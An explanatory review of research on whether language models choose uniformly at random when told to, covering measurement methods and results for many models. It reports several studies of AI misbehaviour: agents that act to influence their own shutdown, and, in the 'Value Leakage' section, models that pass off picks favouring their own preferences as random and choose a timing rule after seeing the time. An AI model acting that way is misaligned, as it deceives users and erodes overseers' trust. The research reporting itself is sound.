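# Can language models choose uniformly at random when told to?

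## How to tell whether a model has chosen at random

A large language model is a computer program that predicts and continues text. People who use chat assistants and software agents built on these models often want them to pick one option out of several, with every option equally likely. The options may be the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the faces of a coin or four servers to inspect. An explicit instruction to choose this way is a *uniform directive*. A model complies with it if each of the N options has probability 1/N.

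A single reply cannot show whether a model has chosen uniformly at random. Someone who asks for a number from 1 to 10 and gets 7 has learned almost nothing, since a fair draw produces 7 one time in ten. To judge whether the model followed the instruction, researchers have to find the probability it gave each possible answer.

### Why people want random choices

People use chat models to break ties and in place of coin flips (Ansari, 2026, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*). One biased flip rarely does harm, but bias matters when the choices add up or when somebody studies them. For example, a teacher who uses a model to generate a multiple-choice test needs the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, because test-takers can otherwise exploit the pattern (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*).

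In a game, we can calculate exactly how much a player loses by choosing unevenly. In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan to choose among moves with set probabilities, so that an opponent cannot predict the next one. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a patrol agent that inspects one of four servers on each request while an attacker watches its habits. The attacker targets the server that the agent inspects least, and succeeds with probability 1 minus that server's share of inspections. The agent's best policy is to inspect uniformly, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75 per cent. If one server's share drops to 5 per cent, the attacker succeeds 95 per cent of the time, even if the agent divides the remaining inspections evenly.

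*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) examines another use of random draws, "silicon sampling", in which a social scientist gives a model a description of an imaginary survey respondent, asks it a survey question, and treats each reply as one random draw from the answers such people would give. Real opinion is seldom uniform, but a model that cannot draw evenly from five options is unlikely to draw from them in a 40/30/15/10/5 split.

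Some AI safety researchers worry that an agent with goals of its own would resist its operators' attempts to switch it off. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose training agents to have no preference about how long they run before shutdown. They define preference by behaviour, so that an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In training, the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a run length, and the agent cannot tell which lengths it chose before. Its best policy is therefore to pick a length at random and do as well as it can within that length. With two lengths, the ideal is to choose each with probability 0.5. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to a language model, which could either collect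 a coin worth 2, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4.

Thornley and colleagues think such an agent would not toss a coin over whether to obey a real shutdown order. Real options are gambles over many possible run lengths, and they argue that, given some further conditions, the agent would never give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. The evidence so far supports this only in part. *Towards shutdownable agents* summarises later tests in which the training cut the average probability that a model gave something up to influence its own shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. This is a real improvement, but still far from zero. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the agent keeps randomising even where a longer run would let it achieve far more. The proposal is also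 less strict about uniformity than its scoring suggests, because Cullen and colleagues note that the theoretical argument needs only a choice that is non-trivially random, so a lopsided split would do.

### Where the randomness comes from

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A sampler then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

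A prompt is the text at the start of this process. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers make an *instruction-tuned model* by training a base model further on instructions paired with appropriate responses, as Jurafsky and Martin explain.

The sampler produces the randomness, so the model does not have to. Gu and colleagues stress that the sampling step is outside the model. For a coin flip, the model only needs to give "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each. It can do the same computation every time, with no memory of earlier flips, and the answers will still vary as a fair coin's would.

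Samplers usually have a temperature setting, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. The model first computes a score z(w) for each token w. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture gives the probability of w at temperature T as e^(z(w)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely token more likely, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. At zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so no model can look random. If every option is a single token and all have equal scores, they stay equally likely at every temperature above zero.

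Options often do not correspond to single tokens, which makes the model's task harder than the coin example suggests. Gu and colleagues give the example of "move left" and "move right", which share a first token, so the even split has to come at the second. Numbers are harder still, because choosing uniformly among them can require very uneven token probabilities. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time and is asked for a number from 1 to 30. Eleven of the thirty answers begin with 1 (the number 1 itself and 10 to 19), eleven begin with 2, two begin with 3, and one begins with each digit from 4 to 9. To choose uniformly, the model must give the first digit "1" a probability of 11/30 and the first digit "7" only 1/30. After a "1", it must give probability 1/11 to stopping there and 1/11 to each of the ten possible second digits.

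### Measures of distance from uniform

The probabilities with which a model gives each option in reply to one fixed prompt make up its *answer distribution*. The main yardstick here is the total variation distance, or TV, between that distribution and the uniform one:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(i) − 1/N|

where p(i) is the probability of option i and the sum runs over all N options. Ansari reads it as the share of probability sitting on the wrong answers. A coin that comes up heads 70 per cent of the time has a TV of 0.20. A model that always gives the same answer reaches the maximum, 1 − 1/N, which is 0.80 for five options and 0.99 for a hundred. Because the ceiling rises with N, Ansari divides TV by it when comparing ranges of different sizes.

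The other common measure is Shannon entropy, −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), in bits. It is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all N options are equally likely. Thornley and colleagues call it "neutrality" and use it to score how randomly their agents choose between run lengths. Ansari reports an entropy deficit instead, the gap between the maximum and the observed value. Entropy changes little near its maximum, so a high score can hide a noticeable bias. A coin with a 60/40 bias has an entropy of 0.97 bits out of a possible 1. The language model that Cullen and colleagues trained scored 0.96, which is what a 62/38 split would produce.

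Neither measure is very informative unless the model usually gives one of the permitted answers. It may instead open with a pleasantry, refuse, or write a paragraph about randomness. *Valid mass* is the total probability the model assigns to permitted answers in the permitted form. Researchers compute TV from those answers alone, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, so a low TV can be misleading when valid mass is also low. In Ansari's data, Mistral-7B, a base model, had the lowest TV of any model measured on the range 1 to 30, at 0.061, but its valid mass was 0.027, so the TV described less than 3 per cent of its output. OLMo-2-7B, another base model, had a TV of 0.063 with a valid mass of 0.995, which is good evidence that a language model can come close to uniform in practice.

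### Counting independent calls

The obvious way to estimate a model's answer distribution is to send the same prompt many times as *independent calls*, separate requests that don't include one another's answers, and count the results. Jang and colleagues made 200 calls for each condition, Zhao and colleagues 1,000, and Gu and colleagues 1,024. The method works on any model a researcher can query, including commercial models whose inner workings are secret, and it measures the answers a user would actually get.

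TV's weakness is that noise pushes it above zero even for a perfect generator, because the counts come out uneven and TV adds up deviations in both directions without letting them cancel. For n calls over N options, a perfect generator's average TV is roughly √((N − 1)/(2πn)), as long as the expected count for each option is at least several. With 200 calls on five options, this is about 0.06, well below the 0.20 above which Jang and colleagues count a failure.

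If a model is asked 100 times for a number from 1 to 100, each number should come up once on average, so the TV equals the share of numbers that never come up. The probability that a given number never comes up is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A perfectly random generator would therefore show a TV of about 0.37, which is higher than the TV of a coin with an 80/20 bias. Ansari reports that earlier studies typically made around 100 calls per configuration. That is enough to detect a model that names one number 80 times in 100, but far too few to show much about a subtler bias.

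Zhao and colleagues describe the expected error of n independent calls as the model's real bias, which is fixed, plus noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of calls therefore halves the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. Running a true random generator through the same analysis is a useful precaution. Ansari did this with two generators, at 200,000 draws each, and got total variation distances of 0.0040 and 0.0087.

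Statistical tests separate bias from luck more formally. For a list of separate options, researchers use the chi-square test, which adds up (O − E)²/E over all options, where O is the number of times the model chose an option and E is the number expected from a uniform draw. For a continuous range, such as any number between 0 and 1, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It finds the largest gap, at any point in the range, between the fraction of answers below that point and the fraction expected from a uniform draw. If a model never answers below 0.4, for instance, the largest gap is at least 0.4.

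Either test yields a p-value, the probability that a perfect generator would stray at least this far by chance. Gu and colleagues reject uniformity when p is below 0.05, Zhao and colleagues when it is below 0.01. A higher p-value means only that the test did not detect a bias, not that the model is uniform, and the result depends heavily on the number of calls. If a coin that lands heads 53 per cent of the time gives exactly that share in 1,000 flips, the p-value is about 0.06 and the coin passes. If it gives the same share in 10,000 flips, the p-value is about two in a billion and the coin fails. The TV is 0.03 in both cases, so a p-value alone is a poor guide to the size of the bias. The chi-square test also needs an expected count of about five or more per option, according to the course text *Goodness-of-Fit Test*. A study that makes 100 calls on 100 numbers has an expected count of one,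 which is too low.

### Enumeration

Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities can skip the counting. In October 2026 Ansari published a method that computes the answer distribution directly, by working out the probability of every possible answer in turn. For a whole number n, the formula is

P(n) = Σ [ P(v₁ | prompt) × P(v₂ | prompt, v₁) × … ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

Here v is a sequence of tokens that spells n, and v₁, v₂ and so on are its tokens. The vertical bar means "given". The bracket multiplies the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the last factor is the probability that the model then stops. The sum is over the spellings of n. The valid mass is the sum of P(n) over all permitted numbers.

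Without the stop factor, the calculated probabilities are wrong. The compliant model that writes a number from 1 to 30 digit by digit begins with "1" with probability 11/30, because 1 and the ten numbers from 10 to 19 all start with that digit. Omitting the stop factor makes the answer 1 seem eleven times as likely as 17, and the thirty "probabilities" add up to 1.7. Multiplying 11/30 by the 1/11 chance of stopping after the "1" gives the correct probability, 1/30.

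Most models have different tokens for "17" with and without a leading space, so Ansari adds the probabilities of both. Ansari doesn't count rarer spellings, such as "1" followed by "7" in a model that has a single token for 17, so each P(n) is a slight underestimate. With 100 options, the computation takes at most 200 short runs of the model.

Ansari checked enumeration against 5,000 sampled replies from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The probability of the *modal answer*, the one the model gives most often, was 0.579 by enumeration and 0.587 by sampling. TV was 0.708 by enumeration and 0.728 by sampling. Ansari attributes the gap in TV to the upward bias of sampled TV, but only about 720 of the 5,000 replies were valid answers, so chance could also explain it. The agreement is close, but one model in one condition is limited evidence for a method that Ansari applies to 18 model lines.

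Enumeration has no sampling noise, and it separates the model's own probabilities from the effects of the sampler's settings, whereas counting measures the two together. It has two serious limits. First, providers of closed commercial models do not disclose the full probabilities. Some services reveal the top 20 candidates for the next token, which Jang and colleagues used with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but this is enough only for a small set of options such as a coin flip, not for a hundred numbers. Second, when a model writes out reasoning before it answers, Gu and colleagues note that the reasoning may already determine the answer, so probabilities read afterwards reflect that earlier choice. Ansari switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models, where it is on by default. For a reasoning model in ordinary use, counting is still the better method.

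### Equal frequencies without independence

All of these measures depend only on how often each option comes up, so a sequence can score perfectly without being random. The digits 0 to 9 in order, repeated a hundred times, have a TV of zero, but anyone who has seen the first ten can predict the rest. Gu and colleagues found something close to this when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a *batch request*, which asks for many random digits in one reply. In some cases the values repeated every ten places.

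Autocorrelation, the correlation between a sequence and a copy of itself shifted by some number of places, can reveal patterns in a model's choices. For independent draws, it should be near zero at every shift. A peak at a shift of ten indicates a ten-step cycle, and negative values at short shifts mean that the model tends to avoid what it has just written. When each choice is requested in a separate call, the model has no access to its other answers, so the draws don't influence one another, however biased they may be. When the model makes many choices in one response, it conditions on everything it has already written, so it can even out its counts and become predictable in the process. This doesn't matter for a simulated survey, where only the totals are used, but a patrol schedule that an attacker can predict is worthless even if it is perfectly balanced.

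Averaging over prompts can also make a model look random when it isn't. Suppose ten wordings of the same request each lead a model to one fixed digit, a different digit for each wording. The *pooled distribution*, the average of the ten answer distributions, is exactly uniform. But the TV for each wording is 0.9, the highest possible, and a user who sticks to one wording gets the same digit every time.

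## What models choose when told to choose uniformly

Most instruction-tuned models do not choose uniformly when told to. When researchers send the same prompt in many independent calls, the typical model gives one answer far too often, and some models give the same answer every time. Which answer it is depends on the model and the task. A few models come close to uniform on particular tasks, mainly coin flips, but none has done so across a range of tasks.

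### Numbers, letters, coins and decimals

Jang and colleagues published the most direct test in July 2026. They asked GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, for a uniform random pick in five formats, with 200 independent calls for each at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97 per cent of calls for one from 1 to 10. It gave heads in 85 per cent of coin flips and G in 47 per cent of picks from the alphabet. Its decimals between 0 and 1 averaged 0.55, and all lay between 0.27 and 0.76. A uniform generator would put about half its draws outside that range.

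GPT-4o never chose many of the options. In 200 calls it produced only 15 of the 100 numbers, where a uniform generator would produce about 87. It produced only four of the numbers from 1 to 10 and 16 of the 26 letters, where a uniform generator would almost certainly have produced every number and letter. The range 1 to 10 was the worst case, with a total variation distance (TV) of 0.87 out of a possible 0.90. The coin had a TV of 0.35 out of a possible 0.50.

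Gu and colleagues think models favour 42, a well-known joke answer, and 7 because both are common in training text. That may explain why 42 is the most common choice, but ruling it out does not make the other 99 numbers equally likely. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it never did in 200 calls, but it picked 37 in 52 per cent of them. With 7 ruled out, it picked 3 in 71 per cent of calls. With the letter G ruled out, it picked 22 of the remaining 25 letters at least once, and the most common, K, made up only 16 per cent of its choices, but the total variation distance (TV) from uniform was still 0.485.

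### The same test on other models

Jang and colleagues repeated the test on five more models, again with 200 calls per task. The table also includes their results for two tasks from a companion test, choosing evenly from the numbers 1 to 5 and flipping a fair coin. The highest possible TV is 0.80 for the five numbers and 0.50 for the coin.

| Model | Favourite from 1–100 | Share of calls | Different numbers given | TV, 1–5 | TV, fair coin |
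|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 | 0.743 | 0.475 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 0.295 | 0.195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 | 0.600 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 | 0.630 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 | 0.735 | 0.269 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, gave the same answer in every call on all three tasks. It always chose 47 from 1 to 100, the same number from 1 to 5, and the same side of the coin. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but it still gave 73 in 11 per cent of its 200 calls, or about 22 times. In 200 uniform draws from 1 to 100, the most frequent number typically comes up six or seven times.

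Gemini 3 Flash's coin flips are the clearest case of near-uniform choice. Their TV of 0.055 means a split of about 111 to 89, and a fair coin is at least that uneven about one time in seven. But the same model gave 42 in 91 per cent of calls when choosing from 1 to 100, so its success with the coin doesn't show a general ability to choose evenly. Other models were uneven even with two options. GPT-5.4 split its flips about 139 to 61, and a fair coin would be that uneven less than one time in ten million. DeepSeek V3.2 gave one side in about 95 per cent of calls.

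GPT-4o's coin flips were also more biased in the companion test than in the five-format test. It gave one side in 97.5 per cent of calls (a TV of 0.475), compared with 85 per cent before. A model's bias on nominally the same task can thus differ noticeably between prompts, and each figure in the table describes only one prompt.

Such favourites were also common in a much larger survey, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), which gave 165 commercially served models ten short tasks in July 2026, including naming a random number, letter, colour or city and flipping a coin. Each task came in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and each prompt ran 30 times on most models and 15 times on the most expensive. The models had to answer in one word, with reasoning switched off. For the median combination of model and prompt, the most common answer came up in 71 per cent of calls. In 2,040 of about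 6,600 combinations, the model gave the same answer every time.

These figures describe how models answer random-sounding requests in general more than how well they follow instructions to choose uniformly. Two of the ten tasks were requests for a favourite number or colour, where repeating an answer is reasonable, and the others were requests for something "random", with no requirement of equal probabilities. Bruckner also compares the median entropy, 1.0 bit, with values of up to 6.64 bits for a uniform choice. But the entropy of 30 answers cannot exceed log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, even if all of them differ, so this comparison overstates the shortfall on the larger ranges.

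For numbers from 1 to 100, the survey mostly agrees with Jang and colleagues. Llama 3.3 again favoured 53, and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, as the earlier Sonnet 4.5 had. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 calls. GPT-4o, however, divided its answers among 42, 37 and 57 instead of mostly giving 42, another sign that the strength of a preference varies with the prompt. Ansari also found that smaller open models usually favoured 7 from 1 to 10, and that 42 was their most common favourite from 1 to 100.

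Bruckner wanted to check whether a company that sells access to a model is really running the model it advertises. This works because each model's biases are fairly stable. Bruckner compared answer distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers to a prompt, and 0.489 between halves from two different models. When different companies served the same model, its answers differed more than repeated sampling from one company would explain, but usually less than the answers of two different models.

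### An agent that guards four servers

In an April 2026 paper, Gu and colleagues ran their server patrol on three of Google's Gemini models. They told the agent in the prompt to choose one of the servers A, B, C and D with equal probability, and explained that an attacker could otherwise exploit any pattern in its choices, so the model didn't have to work out that it should randomise. They made 1,024 independent calls.

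As in the earlier example, the attacker targets the least-inspected server and succeeds with probability 1 − min p(i), where p(i) is the share of inspections that go to server i. The four shares add up to 1, so the smallest is at most one quarter, and no patrol can reduce the attacker's success rate below the 75 per cent that an even split gives.

The attacker would succeed 96.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These rates imply that the least-inspected server received 3.4 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's inspections and about 0.1 per cent of each of the other two models', or roughly one call in 1,024. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70.0 per cent of calls, B in 29.7, A in 0.2 and D in 0.1.

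A patrol that chose uniformly would stop one attack in four, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would stop about one in a thousand. Always inspecting C would stop none, so the model does barely better by alternating between B and C.

TV is a poor measure of the damage here, because the damage depends only on how often the patrol visits its least-visited server. Gemini 3.1 Pro's distribution has a TV of 0.50, two-thirds of the maximum for four options. A patrol that divided its inspections evenly among three servers and never visited the fourth would have a TV of only 0.25, but an attacker would beat it every time by attacking the fourth.

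Gu and colleagues calculated the success rates from the inspection counts and did not run a live attacker. They assumed that the attacker knows the agent's habits, which would not take long to learn. An attacker who watched twenty inspections by Gemini 3.1 Pro would usually see it inspect only servers B and C, and an attack on either of the other servers would then succeed at least 99.8 per cent of the time.

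In the same paper, Gu and colleagues found a similar bias when they asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with four options and give the answer. The correct answer was usually C. This is weaker evidence about whether models follow instructions to choose uniformly, because the request, as the paper describes it, did not tell the model to place the answer at random.

### Rock-paper-scissors

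In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours one move gives the opponent an advantage. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both players choose each move with probability one third. In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to reason about the equilibrium and then pick a move. They made 100 independent calls to each model at a temperature of 1.

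Every model correctly stated that each move should have probability one third, but most then chose very unevenly. The median total variation (TV) distance from uniform across the 20 models was 0.30, and the maximum possible for three options is 0.667. Qwen-2.5-Max reached that maximum by making the same move in all 100 games. Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.657), o3-mini (0.647) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.637) came close. Guo and colleagues also list Grok-3 among the extreme cases, but its distance in their table is only 0.213.

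GPT-4-turbo came closest to uniform, at 0.107, which corresponds to playing its most frequent move in 44 of 100 games. A chi-square test gives a p-value between about 0.04 and 0.08, depending on how the other 56 games were divided, so 100 games are too few to tell whether GPT-4-turbo was biased.

The evidence is firmer for GPT-4o because Guo and colleagues extended its run to 1,000 games. It chose rock 432 times, paper 394 times and scissors 174 times, a total variation distance of 0.16 from uniform. That is much closer to uniform than its choice of numbers, but an opponent who always played paper would still win 43 per cent of games and lose 17 per cent.

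The experiment does not strictly test an instruction to choose uniformly, because the prompt contains no instruction to randomise, only to reason about the equilibrium and then give one exact action. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, all three moves have the same expected result, so a model that always picks rock makes no mistake in any single game. This habit is a disadvantage only when an opponent can predict it.

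In a follow-up, Guo and colleagues asked models to choose from six meaningless strings of letters and told them that each string must have a probability of one sixth. The models still chose unevenly, strongly preferring strings near the middle of the list, so an unclear instruction can't account for the whole failure.

The researchers also tried other games, including matching pennies, in which each player secretly chooses heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time, but GPT-4o chose heads in 81 per cent of games, and OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models chose it nearly every time.

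The results for Morra are harder to interpret. In this game, each player shows one to five fingers and guesses the total. Models often guessed six. Guo and colleagues count this as a bias because they expect each guess to have a probability of one tenth. But if both players show each number equally often, six is the most likely total, with a probability of one in five, so guessing it often may be sensible.

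Guo and colleagues tested whether word frequency explains the preference for rock, which 11 of the 20 models showed regardless of the order in which the prompt listed the moves. If models favoured the most common word in their training text, they should favour paper. In Dolma, a public collection of such text, "paper" appears about 274 million times, "rock" 114 million and "scissors" 5 million. These counts are only a rough check, because most uses of "paper" have nothing to do with the game. In a more informative experiment, the researchers replaced the three moves with meaningless random ten-letter strings. The choices remained uneven, so the bias doesn't depend on word associations, though they may well strengthen it.

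### Stating the odds and acting on them

In other tests, as in rock-paper-scissors, models can describe the right probabilities but don't follow them when choosing. Gu and colleagues found that the reasoning that models wrote before choosing usually showed a good grasp of the target distribution, but their choices were still biased. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a target of 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. It stated these probabilities correctly when asked, but chose A in all 200 calls when asked for one choice per call.

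In an example from Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o writes that each move should have a probability of one third and that it will choose at random, then names a move. A fair player could write the same thing, so an ordinary user has little reason to suspect a bias.

Stating the odds is also easier for a language model than following them. The correct statement is the same in every call, so the model can put nearly all its probability on it and be right every time. A random choice has no single correct answer, so the model has to spread its probability over the options in the right proportions, and a strong preference for any one of them is an error.

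Jang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o was ignoring the target altogether. With no target, it chose A in all 200 calls, just as it had with the 70/30 target. When they swapped the probabilities to give B 70 per cent, it chose B in all 200. They also asked for an even split between 1 and 5, with the numbers 2, 3 and 4 forbidden. GPT-4o never gave a forbidden number, but it gave 1 every time.

One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o uses the stated probabilities to find the single best answer, which in a 70/30 split is the 70 per cent option. When it is told to choose uniformly, no option is better than the others, so it would choose the one it already tends to pick. The swap test fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, and the explanation doesn't show why Gemini 3 Flash's coin flips are nearly fair.

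### Random picks that match a model's preferences

A bias towards a favourite number is usually harmless, but bias matters more when the options differ in ways people care about. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues tested such a case in July 2026 with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. They first asked each model to score 100 leisure activities from 0 (strong dislike) to 100 (strong preference). In separate conversations, they described a group of friends in Los Angeles who couldn't agree on a plan, and asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random, without considering any preferences.

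If the picks were random, an activity's score would not correlate with how often the model chose it. For GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, the correlation was 0.82. The other models in the comparison also favored higher-scoring activities, except Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at their maximum reasoning setting.

The exception does not show that the two Claude models choose uniformly. Betley and colleagues used 10,000 random pairings, and 100 activities can form 4,950 pairs, so each pair came up only about twice. The experiment therefore measures a pattern across many prompts, not how a model's answers to any one prompt are distributed. A model that always chose the same activity from a given pair, for reasons unrelated to its scores, would also show a correlation of zero. Similarly, the 0.82 for GPT-5.5 shows that its picks followed its preferences closely, but not how far its choice within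 a typical pair was from 50/50.

The models rarely disclosed the bias and mostly presented the pick as random, so users would have no reason to suspect it. Sometimes they did this even when a summary of the model's reasoning indicated that it had deliberately chosen the activity it preferred.

An inability to produce randomness does not fully explain these results. In another version of the test, the models could call a function that returned the current time to a millionth of a second. A model can use this to choose fairly if it decides beforehand that, say, an even last digit means the first activity. GPT-5.5 checked the time in every reply, yet the correlation fell only to 0.53, because it often chose the rule after seeing the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same in one pairing, where it had scored a hike up Mount Baldy at 73 and a night of bottle service at a club at 20.5. It used different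 rules for different times, and chose the hike in both examples that Betley and colleagues print.

It is less clear whether the scores represent the model's own preferences. They could instead reflect what the model predicts would be good for the user, in which case it would be disobeying an explicit instruction in order to help. Betley and colleagues collected separate scores for user welfare and found that stated preferences usually explained the picks better. But the two sets of scores were highly correlated, and the researchers could not rule out that the model was trying to help.

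## The wording of the instruction

Researchers have tried to make models choose more evenly by telling them that earlier answers were uneven, naming the bias, or giving examples of a fair set of answers. New wording often changes how frequently a model gives its most common answer, and sometimes makes a different answer the most common. But in none of these experiments did it produce an even choice among more than two options in independent calls.

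### Seven corrections to a plain request

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five tasks, each in eight versions, and made 200 independent calls for each version of each task. Two of the tasks, picking a number from 1 to 5 and flipping a fair coin, require a uniform choice. The first version was a plain request, and each of the other seven added a correction. One correction mentions "mode collapse", the researchers' term for a model's tendency to repeat the same answer. The table shows the TV from uniform, which has a maximum of 0.80 for the five numbers and 0.50 for the coin.

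| Version | What the prompt adds | TV, 1–5 | TV, coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing | 0.743 | 0.475 |
| Feedback | The model's measured answers on the task, and a request to match the target | 0.655 | 0.305 |
| Apology | The user's apology for unclear instructions, and the target again | 0.685 | 0.295 |
| Third person | The measured answers and the target, described as those of "the assistant" | 0.590 | 0.500 |
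| Naming the bias | A mention of mode collapse, and an instruction to counteract it | 0.580 | 0.500 |
| Examples | 20 shuffled answers in the target proportions | 0.650 | 0.485 |
| Silent steps | Four steps to follow without writing them down | 0.700 | 0.110 |
| Written algorithm | A sampling procedure to write out before answering | 0.700 | 0.435 |

With 200 calls per version, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 0.05, so the silent steps and the written algorithm did not clearly help on the number task, and the apology's effect was borderline. The other four corrections reduced the bias only a little. After the plain request, GPT-4o gave the number 3 in 94 per cent of calls. When the researchers quoted that figure back to it, it still gave one particular number in about 86 per cent of calls.

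The lowest value on the number task, 0.580, could mean that the model gave one number in 78 per cent of calls, or that two numbers together made up 98 per cent. Either way, someone who knew which number the model gave most often could guess its answer at least 49 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a fair draw.

The two corrections that had worked best for numbers failed for the coin. GPT-4o gave the same side in all 200 calls with the third-person wording, and again when the prompt named the bias. Feedback and the apology did better, lowering the share of the more common side from 97.5 per cent to about 80. But in the same researchers' five-format test, another plain request for a coin flip had produced a share of 85 per cent, so any change of wording might have produced much of the improvement.

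Only the silent steps made a difference that a user would notice. In that version, the model had to acknowledge the target, identify the options, mentally simulate a draw and report the result. The coin flips split 61% to 39%, the only result on either even-choice task below the 0.20 threshold that Jang and colleagues set for failure. The flips were still biased, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven in only about two of every thousand runs of 200 flips.

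There is little reason to expect the same gain on other tasks or models. The prompt told GPT-4o to respond with only the result, so it could not write out the steps, and they could affect its answer only as extra words in the prompt. The same steps hardly changed its choice of numbers. The coin result is also the best of seven attempts, and Jang and colleagues report the corrections only for GPT-4o. Newer models start from very different levels of bias and might respond differently.

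### A request for the single best answer

The swap test suggested that GPT-4o treats a stated distribution as a request for its single best answer, and the corrections offer a way to check this. If it does, rewording should matter little when one answer is clearly more likely than the other, and more when neither is. The results roughly fit this prediction. On the 70/30 task, seven of the eight versions had a TV of exactly 0.300 from the target, the value for a model that always answers A. On the coin, where both sides are equally likely, the same eight versions had TVs from 0.110 to 0.500.

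Naming the bias was the exception on the 70/30 task, where it reduced the TV to 0.125. On another task, however, it raised the TV from 0.600 to 0.780. In that task, the numbers 1 and 5 should each have come up 40 per cent of the time, 2 and 4 should each have come up 10 per cent of the time, and 3 never. A TV of 0.780 is possible only if at least 78 per cent of the answers were 2, 3 or 4, which should have made up 20 per cent between them. GPT-4o, told to counteract its tendency to repeat the most likely answer, apparently overcorrected and avoided the likely answers. Averaged over all five tasks, naming the bias did no better than the plain request.

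The model's token probabilities also support the best-answer reading. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between GPT-4o's top two answers in nats, where a gap of g means the first answer is e^g times as likely as the second. A correct 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85. With no target in the prompt, the gap was 6.50, which makes the first answer about 665 times as likely as the second. Stating the 70/30 target widened the gap to 14.75, or about 2.5 million to one, which moved the model even further from the correct split.

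The gap also widened from 0.00 to more than 16 on a target of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. A gap of 0.00 before the instruction is unusual and may only reflect how the values were recorded, so the 70/30 result is more reliable.

Both of these targets were unequal, and the researchers report no such before-and-after comparison for a uniform one. A uniform instruction may not widen the gap at all, because it doesn't indicate which answer to prefer, as unequal probabilities do. The closest measurement comes from the task with an even split between 1 and 5 and the other numbers forbidden. The correct gap there is zero, and the measured gap was 9.21, or about 10,000 to one. But with no measurement from before the instruction, we can't tell whether the instruction widened the gap, narrowed it or had no effect.

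Other models fit the best-answer reading to varying degrees. If a model were giving the best answer, it would repeat one answer in nearly every call, both on the 70/30 target and on a three-way target of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one answer in every call on both. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77 per cent of calls on the 70/30 target, fairly close to the correct 70, but in 94.5 per cent on the three-way target. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 99 per cent and 66 per cent.

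The reading predicts only that a model told to choose uniformly will give its usual answer. When the exclusion tests banned that answer, GPT-4o mostly replaced 42 with 37 and 7 with 3. In 200 calls, it used 7 of the 9 remaining numbers on the smaller range, up from 4 of 10, and its TV fell from 0.87 to 0.66. On the range 1 to 100, it used 20 of the 99 remaining numbers, up from 15 of 100, but its TV was still 0.854. The TV before the ban can't have been above 0.92, because 15 different numbers came up, so any improvement was small.

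The idea that the model searches for one best answer is harder to reconcile with the letter results, because GPT-4o picked many different letters once G was ruled out. It doesn't explain why the model falls back on one favourite number but many letters.

GPT-4o never gave a banned answer in the 600 calls of the exclusion tests. A ban applies to each answer separately, whereas no single answer can violate an instruction to choose with equal probabilities. Making the instruction more explicit helps much more reliably with a ban than with equal probabilities.

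### Neutral requests and uniform directives

To measure the effect of telling a model to choose uniformly, one would compare that instruction with a neutral request such as "choose one", using the same options in the same order. Few researchers have published such a comparison, and the closest experiments all differ from it in some important way.

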